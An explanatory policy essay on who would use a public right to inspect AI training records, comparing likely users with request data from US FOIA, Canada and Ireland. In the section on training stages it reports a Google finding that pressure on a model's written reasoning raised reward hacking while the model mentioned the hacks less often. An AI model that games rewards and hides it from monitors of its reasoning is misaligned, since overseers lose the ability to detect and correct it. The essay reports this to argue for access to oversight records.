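# Who would use a public right to inspect AI training records

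## What a right to inspect AI training records would cover

Training records are the documents and data that show how a developer made an AI model. They include the datasets and their sources, rules for filtering them, human feedback, rules for rewarding the model, logs of training runs and notes on what went wrong. Most AI companies keep nearly all of this private. In 2024 California and the European Union adopted laws that require developers to publish short descriptions of their training data, and legislators elsewhere have proposed similar or stronger duties. Supporters of these laws usually have particular readers in mind. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) names copyright holders, privacy advocates and critical AI researchers as the people disclosure should help to hold companies to account. It is uncertain whether they would be the main users of a wider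 right to inspect the records, since rival companies, lawyers and people curious about their own data could also use it.

People who work on AI safety have a distinct reason to want access to training records, which is to learn why a model might pursue aims or habits its developers did not intend. Checking records for this purpose is called alignment-relevant scrutiny here, because alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. How much a public right would help depends first on which records it opens.

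### How developers train a model and what each stage leaves behind

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training tunes those numbers until the model produces useful text. Few developers publish a full account of this process, but ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre do so for their Apertus family of models. Their technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), gives a good idea of what an inspector could find at a developer that keeps and releases its records.

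The first Apertus models learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in more than 1,000 languages, and the team maintains a public spreadsheet with the version and licence of every source. After collecting the data, the team filters out personal information, toxic text and web pages whose owners have told crawlers to stay away. The exact wording of a filtering rule can greatly change how much data it removes, and a developer could describe two very different rules as "respecting opt-outs". For one collection of web pages with images, a rule that accepted only sites in a known database of crawler instructions would have discarded roughly 96% of the material. The rule the team uses for text, which excludes sites known to have opted out, removes roughly 2%.

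In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in the data. The records from this stage include a recipe for mixing the datasets, a log of the model's error over time and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. In the Apertus recipe, a single filtered web collection supplied 47.5% of the text early on and 20.5% at the end, when the team shifted towards mathematics and code. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which covers a similar open project trained on hardware from the chip maker AMD, accompanies a release of checkpoints from every major stage.

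Post-training is the later stage, in which feedback and rewards shape how the model behaves. The Apertus team first trained the model on about 3.7 million example conversations and other text tasks. Then the model attempted problems, and a program rewarded the correct answers. Computer code, for instance, earned a reward only if it passed every test. Finally, another AI model scored competing answers. It scored a fixed set of answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. When it scored fresh answers during training, however, the team used only the helpfulness score, because the four scores were highly correlated and using one was faster. That may well be a sound choice, but someone worried about models that please users at the expense of the truth would want to know about it, and a list of datasets would not include it.

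Notes on failures and discarded experiments are less tidy and often more revealing. Xu and colleagues threw away their first training run for the smaller model, partly because the data mix had left out the best English web text, the mathematics and the code without anyone noticing. The files were in people's personal directories and nobody had a complete list. In another experiment, the team repeated some instruction data five times. Benchmark scores rose, but safety behaviour got worse because the model had learned a small set of refusals too closely. The team also found that captions in an outside image dataset still contained fragments of the prompt used to produce them. The model sometimes repeated those fragments, an unintended habit that could be traced to the data.

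Copyright questions mostly concern records of collection, licences and filtering. Privacy questions concern the same records, plus any user conversations a developer uses in post-training. Alignment questions can involve the raw data, as the caption example shows, but much of the relevant evidence is in the feedback, reward rules, logs and incident notes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains a sharper example, which Cheng (2026) reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google's researchers re-examined a small, non-production training run that had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, signs of reward hacking (earning the reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) rose by a relative 26%, while talk of hacking in the written reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose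 from 11.2% to 36.4%. An outsider with the complete training dataset but not the reward set-up or the logs would have had little chance of finding this.

Commercial developers probably hold more records than the Apertus team published. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, lists training run records, checkpoint histories, logs of computing use, design decisions and board minutes among the records an auditor might request. But a right to inspect covers only what someone has kept. JCOTS's *AI Training Data Transparency*, a 2025 brief from a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, observed that companies were not required to document their training process. Even the Apertus team lost parts of its processed data to an automatic deletion policy halfway through the project, and recovered them only because it had saved the preparation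 scripts.

### Levels of access to the data

"Transparency" can mean anything from a paragraph on a website to a copy of the whole dataset. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possibilities into levels and matches common policy aims to the lowest level that would serve them. The documentation level covers both the data and its supply chain, including vendors, contracts, consent and the pay of data workers. Three degrees of access to the data rank above documentation. A membership query checks whether a given work or document is in a training dataset.

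| Level | What the asker receives | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A description of the data and its suppliers | Does the training data include personal information? | Does it include my novel? |
| Membership query | A yes or no about one item | Does it include my novel? | Does the data represent speakers of my language fairly? |
| Partial access | A sample or selected portion | Does the data represent speakers of my language fairly, if the sample is large and random? | Is one particular document missing from the rest of the data? |
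| Full access | Whole datasets from one or more stages | Does a paraphrase or translation of my novel appear anywhere? | Which behaviour did the developer reward, and why? |

The answer to a membership query depends on what counts as a match. Shen and colleagues point out that a plain text search misses paraphrases and translations. A model can also combine fragments to reproduce a passage that never appeared in its training data. The person asking cannot check the answer, because that would require access to the data.

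The scheme has a larger gap for alignment because it covers only data. In discussing bias, the paper notes that a developer can give some examples more weight through the design of the training algorithm, which no transparency requirement currently covers. Nor does any requirement cover reward code or incident notes. Even a law that granted full data access could therefore leave out some of the records that safety researchers most need. Its users would therefore skew towards people with copyright or privacy questions.

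### Who would have to hand the records over

A law can open records by letting people request them from the developer or from a government agency that holds a copy, or by requiring the developer to publish them. Publishing records without waiting for a request is called proactive disclosure.

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), enacted in 1966, lets "any person" request records from federal agencies. That includes corporations, foreign governments and noncitizens, according to *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a legal overview for the Congressional Research Service (Barczewski, 2024). The act does not cover private businesses' own records (US Census Bureau, *What is a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request?*).

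FOIA covers a developer's records only if an agency has obtained them and controls them when the request arrives. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), an agency had the right to take custody of data that a private recipient of federal grant money had generated, but it had not done so. The Supreme Court held that FOIA does not apply to records "which merely could have been obtained". By the same reasoning, a regulator's power to demand a training log would not give the public access under FOIA until the regulator took a copy. Even then, the agency could rely on FOIA's exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. An agency that trained its own model would be in a different position because it would have created the records itself.

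The records public bodies hold can contain so little detail that a successful request would yield only marketing material. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what vendors tell public-sector buyers about their AI systems, reproduces an object-detection supplier's answer to a question about training data. The supplier replied that its staff had curated in-house and commercial datasets, "collected with proprietary methods", and that the collection was legal.

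As of December 2026 no jurisdiction appears to give the general public a right to request a private developer's training records. Shen and colleagues found in January that no current policy mandates even membership queries, though they concentrated on California and the European Union and did not survey every country. The nearest existing right is a narrower one in European data protection law, which lets people ask a company what personal data it holds about them. Proposals to go further have tended to favour particular groups. The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let copyright owners subpoena training records. According to JCOTS, a Virginia bill that failed in 2025 would have let members of the public request the deletion of training data and required developers to post descriptions of it. In Britain more than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*,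 for a duty to disclose copyrighted works. The government responded in August 2026 by committing to look at best practice.

Proactive disclosure has advanced furthest, with California's AB 2013 and the European Union's AI Act both requiring summaries of training data. Orr objects that summaries describe what went into a dataset but not why the developer chose it, so readers have little to contest. More detailed duties raise practical problems. In June 2026 California's legislature was considering AB 412, which would make developers identify and disclose the copyrighted works they had used. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) argued in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* that developers could not comply in practice. Copyright attaches to a work as soon as someone creates it, so a list of protected works in a web-scale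 dataset would have to cover a large part of the web.

### Five groups who might ask

A general right to inspect training records is therefore hypothetical, as are its users. If it were open to "any person", as FOIA is, five groups would have an obvious reason to use it.

Safety researchers would look for the causes of unintended behaviour, and would need post-training records more than lists of web pages. Journalists would look for stories. JCOTS reports that journalists and researchers have already found toxic content, copyrighted works and photographs of identity documents in open datasets. Competitors would want to learn how their rivals' models were trained. The AI company xAI, in its lawsuit against AB 2013, complained that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". Shen and colleagues agree that openness about data could help new firms enter the market, but they count this as a benefit.

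Litigants would want training records as evidence for copyright and privacy claims. These claims are usually a better prospect than suing over a poor disclosure, which offers private parties little under California law because they can obtain an injunction or restitution but no civil penalties. First-person requesters are people who ask for records about themselves, and here the term also covers creators who ask whether a developer used their work. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know about a single drawing. A summary under AB 2013 might name a source and a collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

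The groups overlap. A lawyer may file for a novelist, and a researcher may work for a rival laboratory, so the category a request is filed under will not always show its purpose.

Because a public right to inspect AI training records does not exist, nobody can count its users. The best available evidence is counts from existing disclosure systems, which record what people did when they had to write a request, wait and sometimes pay, or when they had to find a public file and open it. Surveys would be weaker evidence, because people can say they would like to see training records without making any effort to see them. Lawmakers' statements of purpose are weaker still, because they describe the readers lawmakers hoped for.

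The main weakness of FOIA figures as a guide is that both the records and the people requesting them differ. Many people who write to a government agency have some business with it, such as a contract or an immigration case. The people with a stake in an AI model include anyone who has ever posted text online, and most of them have no personal file to request. A government letter takes a few minutes to read, whereas analyzing trillions of tokens, reward code and training logs takes specialist skill and a lot of computing power. That would discourage casual requests for the full data, but a simple membership query would face almost no barrier. FOIA percentages therefore won't apply directly to training records. The rough ranking of groups is more likely to carry over, particularly where people would have the same motive in both settings, such as winning a lawsuit or watching a rival.

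## Who files freedom of information requests in the United States and Canada

US federal agencies received 1,707,197 FOIA requests in fiscal 2025, more than twice as many as in 2015. According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), 60% of them went to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the main immigration agencies. The Department of Justice came second with 9%. The summary breaks requests down by agency, outcome and processing time but not by requester type. Agencies do not even have to report how many people ask for their own files, according to a review by the federal FOIA ombudsman, OGIS (2021).

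Most information about requester types comes from journalists and academics who obtained agencies' request logs, often through FOIA requests. Agencies sort requesters into categories to decide what to charge. Commercial requesters pay for search, review and copying. News media and educational or scientific institutions pay only for copying, and everyone else pays for search and copying. The categories are a rough guide to who is asking, because a business saves money if it can avoid the commercial label. People requesting records about themselves have no separate category, so anyone studying the logs has to identify them some other way.

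### Three counts with very different results

Businesses have used FOIA heavily from the start. *Inside FOIA, Inc* (2016), by the law professor Margaret Kwoka, cites a 1972 Congressional Research Service survey in which businesses and law firms made nearly half of the requests, and a 1978 government audit that put their share at 58%. Most of the figures for individual agencies below also come from Kwoka, who has studied the request logs more closely than anyone else.

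The Coalition of Journalists for Open Government's *Frequent Filers* (2006) covers 6,439 requests that 17 departments and agencies received in September 2005. The coalition classified requesters by the agencies' own fee categories and used its own judgement where an agency had assigned none. Commercial requesters made 61% of the requests according to the report's table, though the coalition announced the share as about two-thirds. The 61% is approximate because the table's categories add up to 6,595 requests, mainly because the Environmental Protection Agency's figures don't match its total. Journalists made 6% of the requests and nonprofit groups 3%. Most of the others came from private individuals, including UFO enthusiasts and a divorcee looking for hidden assets.

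The sample covered only one month, and Hurricane Katrina had just prompted a burst of media requests. The choice of agencies matters more. The coalition left out the veterans' and health departments and the Social Security Administration because it was interested in people who ask for records about others, and more than 90% of requests to those agencies came from individuals who wanted personal records. Homeland Security supplied only 34 requests. However, leaving out the health department also removed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is popular with commercial requesters, and the Army had classified almost all its requesters as "other". Daniel Metcalfe, a senior Justice Department official responsible for FOIA, said that 61% "strikes me as way too high an estimate on a government-wide basis", and later counts support his view.

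FOIA Mapper, a project by the data analyst Max Galka, analyzed 229,000 requests to 85 agencies. *Who files the most FOIA requests?* (Schouten, 2017) reported that journalists made 7.6% of them, fewer than businesses, law firms or individuals. Journalists made the most requests at only one agency, the Secret Service. The project's own summary, reproduced in NFOIC's *FOIA Mapper*, calls the 7.6% an estimate, and any pooled figure depends on which agencies contribute the most requests. The site has since gone offline, according to Blutstein in *FOIA News*, so readers can no longer examine the data there.

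A slide presentation by Kwoka gives the broadest breakdown, covering 60 agencies that received 577,892 requests in fiscal 2016, or 73% of the federal total. First-person requesters made 67% of these requests, commercial requesters 8% and news media 2%. The other 23% are unidentified.

The commercial share is 61% in one study and 8% in another because the two studies looked at different parts of the government. Immigration accounts for most of the gap. *Access to Public Records in Immigration Law*, Eagly's review of Kwoka's 2021 book on FOIA, reports that nearly half of all federal requests are for immigration records. In a single year, US Citizenship and Immigration Services received 177,732 requests, and two other Homeland Security agencies received about 65,000 each. About 96% of requests to the three agencies came from people seeking their own records. *Immigration* (Kwoka, 2021) quotes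 a senior privacy official at Homeland Security who complained that immigration records make it impossible to see what is going on in the rest of FOIA.

The effect has probably grown. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Returning FOIA to the Press*, Kwoka puts the share of Homeland Security requests that seek the requester's own records above 95%. If that share held in fiscal 2025, immigrants' requests for their own files came to roughly 970,000, or 57% of all federal requests.

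These people have an unusually strong reason to request their files, which can determine whether they can stay in the country. Eagly points out that immigration proceedings offer no formal right to discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other, so people use FOIA instead. Citizenship applications don't require an AI developer's training logs, and an author who sues an AI company can seek evidence through the court. The 67% is therefore a poor guide to how many first-person requests a right to inspect training records would attract.

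As OGIS summarises Kwoka's research, some people who file first-person requests want evidence for a government proceeding, and some need a document to claim a benefit. Others want material for a private purpose, such as a workplace lawsuit or an insurance policy, and still others have a personal or historical interest. A novelist preparing a copyright claim would resemble the people collecting material for a lawsuit. Someone who wonders whether a model learned from their old forum posts has only a personal interest, and would be more likely to give up if the process were slow.

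### Agencies that hold records about companies

Training records describe a company's products and methods, so agencies that regulate companies or buy from them are a closer comparison than the immigration service. *FOIA, Inc* (Kwoka 2016) examines the request logs of six agencies. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, Kwoka asked nearly two dozen agencies for data, each of which had reported more than 1,000 FOIA requests in fiscal 2013, and only six supplied complete, usable data. These six may not be typical, since they were the ones with the best logs. Kwoka's slides cover four of the six and four other agencies.

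| Agency | What it deals with | Share of requests from commercial requesters |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Logistics Agency | Military purchasing | 95.6% |
| Mine Safety and Health Administration | Safety in mines | 84.9% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Pollution and contaminated sites | 79.4% |
| Food and Drug Administration | Medicines, food and medical devices | 74.9% |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Dangerous products | 74.9% |
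| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Workplace safety | 70.0% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Financial markets and listed companies | 68.6% |
| Wage and Hour Division | Pay and working hours | 56.9% |

The figures for the Defense Logistics Agency, the EPA, the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agree with Kwoka's articles or with Jotwell's account of them, except that *Inside FOIA, Inc* gives the FDA's share as 85% in one passage and three-quarters in another. Only the second figure matches her other work. The slide is the only source for the remaining four figures. The identical values for the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission may be a coincidence.

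Commercial requesters tend to ask for the same kind of document repeatedly. At the Defense Logistics Agency, the vast majority of requests are for summaries of bids for government contracts. About 80% of requests to the EPA used to concern a particular address, mostly from consulting firms checking a property for contamination before a sale. At the SEC, businesses ask for exhibits that companies filed confidentially, sometimes as soon as the confidentiality order expires, which is typically after ten years.

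Firms that investigate companies ahead of a business deal also ask the SEC for thousands of investigation files a year. Barry Walters, then the commission's chief FOIA officer, noted that these firms learn as much from a reply that no records exist as from the records themselves, and sometimes more. Such a reply suggests that the target company is not in trouble. Similarly, a firm that wanted to buy or license an AI model might run thousands of membership queries to estimate its legal risk, without any interest in reading the underlying data.

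Commercial requesters are a minority at some agencies that deal with companies. They made about a third of requests to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer complaints. Individuals made nearly half, and almost all of them wanted information about complaints they had made. Law firms made 20%. At the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, commercial requesters made a little over a third of requests and educational institutions made 15%.

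Journalists concentrate on different offices. In Kwoka's slides, the news media made 30% of requests to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 21% at the Secret Service, 13% at the Transportation Security Administration and 12% at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Journalists would naturally ask such agencies about decisions, failures and public danger. They would find similar material in an AI company's incident notes, but little of it in a spreadsheet of dataset licences.

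Inspection reports and bid summaries are short, standardised and easy to sell, but training logs are not. Commercial demand would therefore be strongest for simple, repeatable items such as lists of sources, licence terms and answers about whether a particular item was in the training data. Rival AI developers have people who can read the logs, so the logs' difficulty would deter them less than it would deter journalists.

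### Information resellers

Many commercial requests come from information resellers, companies that obtain public records in bulk and sell access to them. Kwoka found that resellers made more requests to the FDA than drug manufacturers did. One publisher, FDAnews, charged $997 a year for access to FDA inspection reports, or $117 for a single report. Day & Day sold subscriptions to a database of the Defense Logistics Agency's purchasing records for $1,800 a year. In 2007 one reseller accounted for more than 40% of the FDA's backlog of 20,000 requests, according to a Bloomberg story cited in the Reporters Committee's *Document Resellers Push Up FOIA Backlog at FDA* (2007).

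Brokers have long filed requests for information they can sell. The journalists' coalition described Input, a firm with 180 employees that filed 2,054 requests about government contracts in twelve months to fill gaps in its database. SEC Insight, which had a staff of three, searched SEC records for signs that a listed company was under investigation. Hedge funds and other investors paid up to $50,000 a year for its watch list. The coalition's press release attributes a quarter of commercial requests to brokers in one place and just over 15% in another, and its table supports the lower figure. Three-quarters of the brokers' requests in that table went to the SEC.

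Resellers make it harder to see who wants the records. The coalition found that companies often hire professional requesters to hide their interest in a subject. They have reason to be cautious, because other companies watch the request logs. The drug company Merck made 373 requests to the FDA in the year Kwoka studied, and more than 80% of them were for information about other people's FOIA requests.

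The fee categories can also hide resellers. SECProbes, a business that sold information from SEC files, made 2,498 of the 12,091 requests in the SEC's log, or about 21%. (Jotwell's review gives 12%, which does not fit its own numbers.) The SEC had labelled these as news media requests, but Kwoka looked into the business online and concluded that it belonged in the commercial category. Moving SECProbes there leaves 309 media requests and cuts the media share at the SEC from 23% to under 3%.

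The line between news and business intelligence is not always clear. According to Law Street Media's *How Capitol Forum Sweeps Up FOIA Data*, 89 of the 113 media requests to the FDA in October 2025 came from Capitol Forum, an investigative outlet that sells subscriptions. Capitol Forum may deserve the media label, but a large number of media requests does not necessarily mean that many outlets are filing them.

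AI companies could rarely appear in a log of requests for training records even if they were the main customers of the resellers who filed them. A reseller could collect every developer's source lists and sell comparisons to all of them, or check publishers' catalogues against each new dataset for a fee. Both businesses would need a steady supply of comparable documents, so reselling would be less attractive if each developer kept records in its own format, as developers do now.

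### Canada and Ireland

Canada's figures include how requesters describe themselves and how many decline to do so. The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Observations on the state of the access to information system (2024-2025)* gives each group's share of requests with and without the immigration department, which received 83% of all requests.

| Requester type, 2024–25 | All institutions (202,915 requests) | Without the immigration department (33,928 requests) |
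|---|---|---|
| Business | 46.3% | 18.8% |
| Members of the public | 34.9% | 35.7% |
| Media | 2.9% | 16.5% |
| Academia | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Organisations | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Declined to identify | 8.0% | 20.4% |

These percentages imply that about 93% of Canadian business requests went to the immigration department. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Access to Information and Privacy Statistical Report for 2024–2025 Fiscal Year* explains that the vast majority of requests to that department concern clients' immigration applications. Most of the "businesses" are presumably lawyers and consultants who want a client's file. Kwoka would probably have counted many of these requests as first-person if they had been filed in the United States.

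Roughly three-quarters of the requests from academia also went to the immigration department. Some may have come from migration scholars, but students asking about their own study permits seem a likelier explanation for so many. The figures can't confirm this, but a count of "academic" requests for training records could likewise include many people who were not doing research.

Canadian journalists account for a much larger share of requests when immigration requests are excluded, making 16.5% of them in 2024–25, up from 11.8% a year earlier. The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada describes this increase as a rebound in media engagement, but the number of media requests barely changed. The percentages imply about 5,500 in 2023–24 and 5,600 in 2024–25. The media share rose because the total fell by 28%. The Treasury Board attributed that fall mainly to people using the Privacy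 Act instead of the access law for requests to the border agency, according to a document obtained by Beeby and cited in *A shrinking landscape for transparency*.

Comparisons between Canada and the United States need care mainly because Canadians can request their own records separately, under the Privacy Act. In 2024–25, institutions other than the immigration department received 134,528 of these requests, about four times as many as they received under the access law. If the two types were counted together, first-person requests would make up around 80% of the total and the media share would drop to about 3%, which would make Canada look much more like the United States. A law on training records could create the same split by giving people a simple way to look up their own works or data. Journalists and researchers would then make up a larger share of the remaining requests, even if they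 sent no more than before.

Ireland also records requester types. Its Office of the Information Commissioner counted 46,277 requests to public bodies in 2025. "Clients", a category that appears to mean people who use a body's services, made 56% of them, journalists 16% and businesses 5%. If nearly all the journalists' requests were for non-personal records, journalists made about two-fifths of the requests of that kind, a far larger share than in the United States. The figures don't show why businesses file so few requests. Perhaps the market is too small to support American-style resellers. Still, the Irish case shows that businesses don't always dominate when anyone can file a request.

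Irish public bodies also classify each request as personal, non-personal or mixed, and the share of personal requests depends heavily on what records a body holds. The national health service received 14,760 requests, of which 88% were personal. Government departments received 10,085, of which 37% were personal. The department of finance received no personal requests.

### How much the missing labels could change

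Across all three countries, who requests records from an institution depends largely on the kind of records it holds. The people described in case files request them, as do their lawyers. Businesses request contracts, inspections and filings, while reporters send requests to offices where political decisions or public failures happen. The same law applies to every federal agency in the United States, yet the commercial share of requests ranges from almost nothing at an immigration agency to 96% at the Defense Logistics Agency.

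The unidentified requesters could weaken this conclusion, but they could not change the most important result in the American data. If all of the unidentified 23% in Kwoka's 60 agencies were journalists, the media share would reach 25%, still far below the 67% for first-person requesters. The lead of commercial requesters over journalists is less secure, and would disappear if the unidentified group contained about 35,000 more journalists than businesses. That seems unlikely given how few journalists appear in the logs that identify requesters, and the SECProbes case suggests that errors can also run in the other direction.

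The Canadian ranking is less certain because some requesters decline to identify themselves. Outside the immigration department, their share rose from 11.7% in 2020–21 to 20.4% in 2024–25. If all of them were journalists, the media would narrowly overtake the general public as the largest group. If they resembled the people who did answer, the media share would be about 21% and the academic share just under 7%. The figures don't show which is closer to the truth, and people with something to hide from a competitor or a government press office have a reason not to answer.

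The contrast between Irish hospitals and ministries is based on what people asked for, not on who they said they were, so missing labels cannot explain it. Missing labels also don't easily explain why companies dominate requests for military bid summaries while individuals make nearly half the requests to the Federal Trade Commission. The evidence for a link between the type of record and the type of requester is therefore stronger than the evidence for any national percentage.

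These statistics measure researchers worse than any other group. Kwoka's chart has no separate category for universities or nonprofit groups, so any requests from them must be in the unidentified 23%. Among American bodies whose records bear directly on research, the best figure is from the National Institutes of Health, where educational institutions made 15% of requests. That is about 180 of the 1,198 requests logged in a year, and some of those may have come from universities interested in other people's grants. Commercial requesters outnumbered educational ones by more than two to one.

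## How delay, cost and refusal favour some requesters

The same request can be worth much more to one person than to another, depending on how long they can wait and what they can do after a refusal. US agencies ended fiscal 2025 with a backlog of 339,671 FOIA requests, 27% more than a year earlier, according to the Department of Justice. New requests rose by 14% that year, while the staff handling them fell from the equivalent of 5,628 full-time workers to 4,823. Agencies therefore received about 354 requests per full-time worker, a third more than in fiscal 2024.

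Shaw (2026), in *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?*, reports that more than 600 federal information specialists have resigned or lost their jobs since early 2025, and describes emails that bounce and request portals that don't work. Backlogs don't always grow when staff leave, though. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (Office of Government Information Services, 2026) shows that the Department of Education lost 54% of its FOIA staff and its backlog grew by 84%, while the Treasury lost 39% and its backlog hardly changed.

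A simple request took 49 days on average in fiscal 2025, up from 23 days a decade earlier. The legal limit is normally 20 working days. The average excludes requests that agencies had not yet finished.

Agencies fully granted only 9.5% of the requests they processed. This makes them look more secretive than they are, because they closed about half of all requests without deciding what to release, most often after finding no records. When they did decide, they released everything in 19% of cases, part of the material in 75% and nothing in 6%.

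In 2024–25, Canadian institutions other than the immigration department answered 35.5% of requests late, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to a table from the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada, although the Office describes the change as a decrease. The table implies that the immigration department answered about 19% of its requests late. People seeking immigration files, and their lawyers, were therefore less likely to face a late answer than journalists or academics writing to other departments.

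These delays come from public offices that cannot set their own budgets. An AI company could afford to hire enough staff, but it would have more reason to answer slowly, since the records concern its own conduct. A law could avoid the queue for membership queries by requiring an automated lookup, but someone would still have to find and review logs and incident notes.

### How a queue sorts requesters

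Agencies first decide how hard a request is, and few offices simply work through requests in order of arrival. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) surveyed 193 current and recent federal FOIA staff. Many described sorting requests by complexity, and some hurried through what they called "super simples". They named emails as the hardest records to process, and also complained about videos, text messages and team chats.

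Someone who asks for a standard document by name tends to get an answer sooner than someone who wants to know how officials made a decision. The same would probably be true of requests for an AI developer's records. A dataset licence is a single file, whereas the discussion of a failed training run might be spread over months of chat messages. A copyright lawyer who wanted the licence would therefore have a shorter wait than a safety researcher who wanted the discussion.

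Delay also harms some requesters more than others. An information reseller with hundreds of requests pending receives something every week, so one late answer does little damage. An immigrant who needs a file for a hearing may suffer badly from the delay, but keeps waiting because the file isn't available anywhere else. A reporter can drop the story or find another source. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*, the media lawyer Adam Marshall writes that many reporters have given up on FOIA for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. Safety researchers would have a similar problem if a developer replaced a model before releasing the records that explained its behaviour.

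FOIA lets people with an urgent need ask for faster processing, but agencies can refuse. *A tale of two agencies* (Blutstein 2026) contrasts the fiscal 2025 reports of the Department of Education and the SEC.

| Fiscal 2025 | Department of Education | SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 5,266 | 13,254 |
| Average time for simple requests | about 171 days | about 6 days |
| Average time for complex requests | about 128 days | about 47 days |
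| Backlog at end of year | 4,570 | 494 |
| Requests for faster handling granted | 8 of 375 | 0 of 670 |
| Fee waivers granted | 998 of 1,385 | 3 of 701 |
| Fees collected | $113.04 | $0 |

Businesses made more than two-thirds of the SEC requests that Kwoka studied. There is no similar breakdown for the Department of Education, but about a quarter of its requesters asked for a fee waiver, compared with 5% at the SEC. Agencies grant these waivers when disclosure would help the public understand the government, so the Department of Education probably hears from more journalists, academics and campaigners. Its requesters waited nearly six months for simple records, while an investor asking the SEC about a company typically had an answer within a week. The SEC kept up with its workload and most of its requests came from businesses, so investors may have got quick answers without the agency favouring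 them.

### Closing requests that go quiet

Some agencies shorten their queues by asking people to confirm that they still want an answer. In August 2025 the Department of Energy announced that anyone who had filed a request before October 2024 would have to email it to keep the request open, according to Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025). A professional requester will see such a notice, but someone who filed once, a year or more ago, could easily miss it.

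Agencies also close requests they consider too broad. When the National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified documents, requested records from the Department of Energy, the department's search found 92,823 pages. The department gave the group three business days to clarify the request before treating it as "voluntarily withdrawn". The group's *Clarify or Close* (2026) found agencies setting deadlines of three, five or seven business days.

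The Department of Education counted 1,508 requests as withdrawn in fiscal 2025, or 39% of those it processed. The figure for the whole government was 1.8%. Blutstein does not say why so many people withdrew, and some may have found what they needed elsewhere. Excluding withdrawals, the department processed about 2,400 requests. At that rate, it would need nearly two years to clear its backlog.

A request for training logs would be especially easy to close in this way. Outsiders don't know what a developer calls its files or how it stores them, so their first requests would have to be broad.

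### Requests in bulk and requests written by AI

Companies that file requests in bulk can tolerate having many of them fail. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) summarises an investigation of start-ups that collect records from thousands of public bodies and use AI to turn the records into sales leads. SmartProcure and Pursuit each send about 180,000 requests a year, and a third company, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day. Kyle Rowe, the clerk of a Vermont town of 660 people, used to hear from SmartProcure about once a year. SmartProcure began writing every quarter, and then other companies started writing every month or more often.

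AI tools have also made it easier for individuals to write requests. The University of Florida researcher David Cuillier concluded that AI wrote some or all of at least 29% of the requests the Department of Education received in July 2026, up from almost none before 2025. One month at one department may not be typical, but in the FOIA Advisory Committee's survey, 46% of staff also said they had received AI-generated requests, while 4% said they had not and 50% didn't know. Most of those who had received them estimated that they made up 10% or less of all requests.

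The staff mostly identified requests made with AI by their formal tone, odd wording, repeated errors and speed. One respondent reported 100 requests arriving within seconds. The committee acknowledges that letter templates and ordinary scripts can produce the same signs, so its figures may include requests made without AI.

Easier drafting should help people file their first request, but it may not help them get records. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Britain's information regulator, the ICO, reports complaints from public bodies that AI-written requests can be very long, ask for more and make it harder to tell what the person wants. Agencies tend to put vague, broad requests on the slow track or close them. The ICO says public bodies must still answer AI-written requests that meet the ordinary legal requirements.

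American states have begun to restrict automated requests. California has declared that AI systems are not members of the public. Indiana lets agencies charge people from other states, give residents priority and refuse requests they suspect of data scraping. Newsroom America reports fears that such rules will also burden journalists, researchers and immigration lawyers. They could also burden AI safety researchers. Someone checking whether a model had seen a safety test's questions during training might need to submit thousands of membership queries, which would look like scraping.

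### Who goes to court

Once an agency misses its deadline, a requester can sue. A judge can then order the agency to release records on a fixed schedule, which moves that request ahead of others. The law firm Siri & Glimstad won such an order for a group that wanted the FDA's files on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The agency proposed 500 pages a month, and in 2022 the judge ordered 55,000. Law Street Media's *Over 100 FOIA Requests to Federal Agencies* quotes a later opinion that put the total at 1,200,874 pages.

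The same firm has since asked the agency for its manuals, policies and procedures on Elsa, an AI tool that agency staff use. Another request sought all records on the "development, training and use" of Elsa in planning certain inspections. "Training" could mean training the model or training the staff, but the request resembles those that people would make under a right to inspect AI records. A law firm was among the first to ask about the tool.

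Few FOIA lawsuits come from journalists. Kwoka wrote in 2015 that news organisations made up 1% to 2% of FOIA plaintiffs, and that their share was falling. Nonprofit and advocacy groups have filed a growing number of suits over the past two decades, according to an analysis by Syracuse University's Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse that Judicial Watch reposted. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, had filed one in five of the nonprofit suits since 2001. Both figures are roughly a decade old. Law Street Media's *Analytics Reveal Freedom of Information Act Litigation Over a Decade* (2025) reports that the number of FOIA suits has grown since 2015, though not every year.

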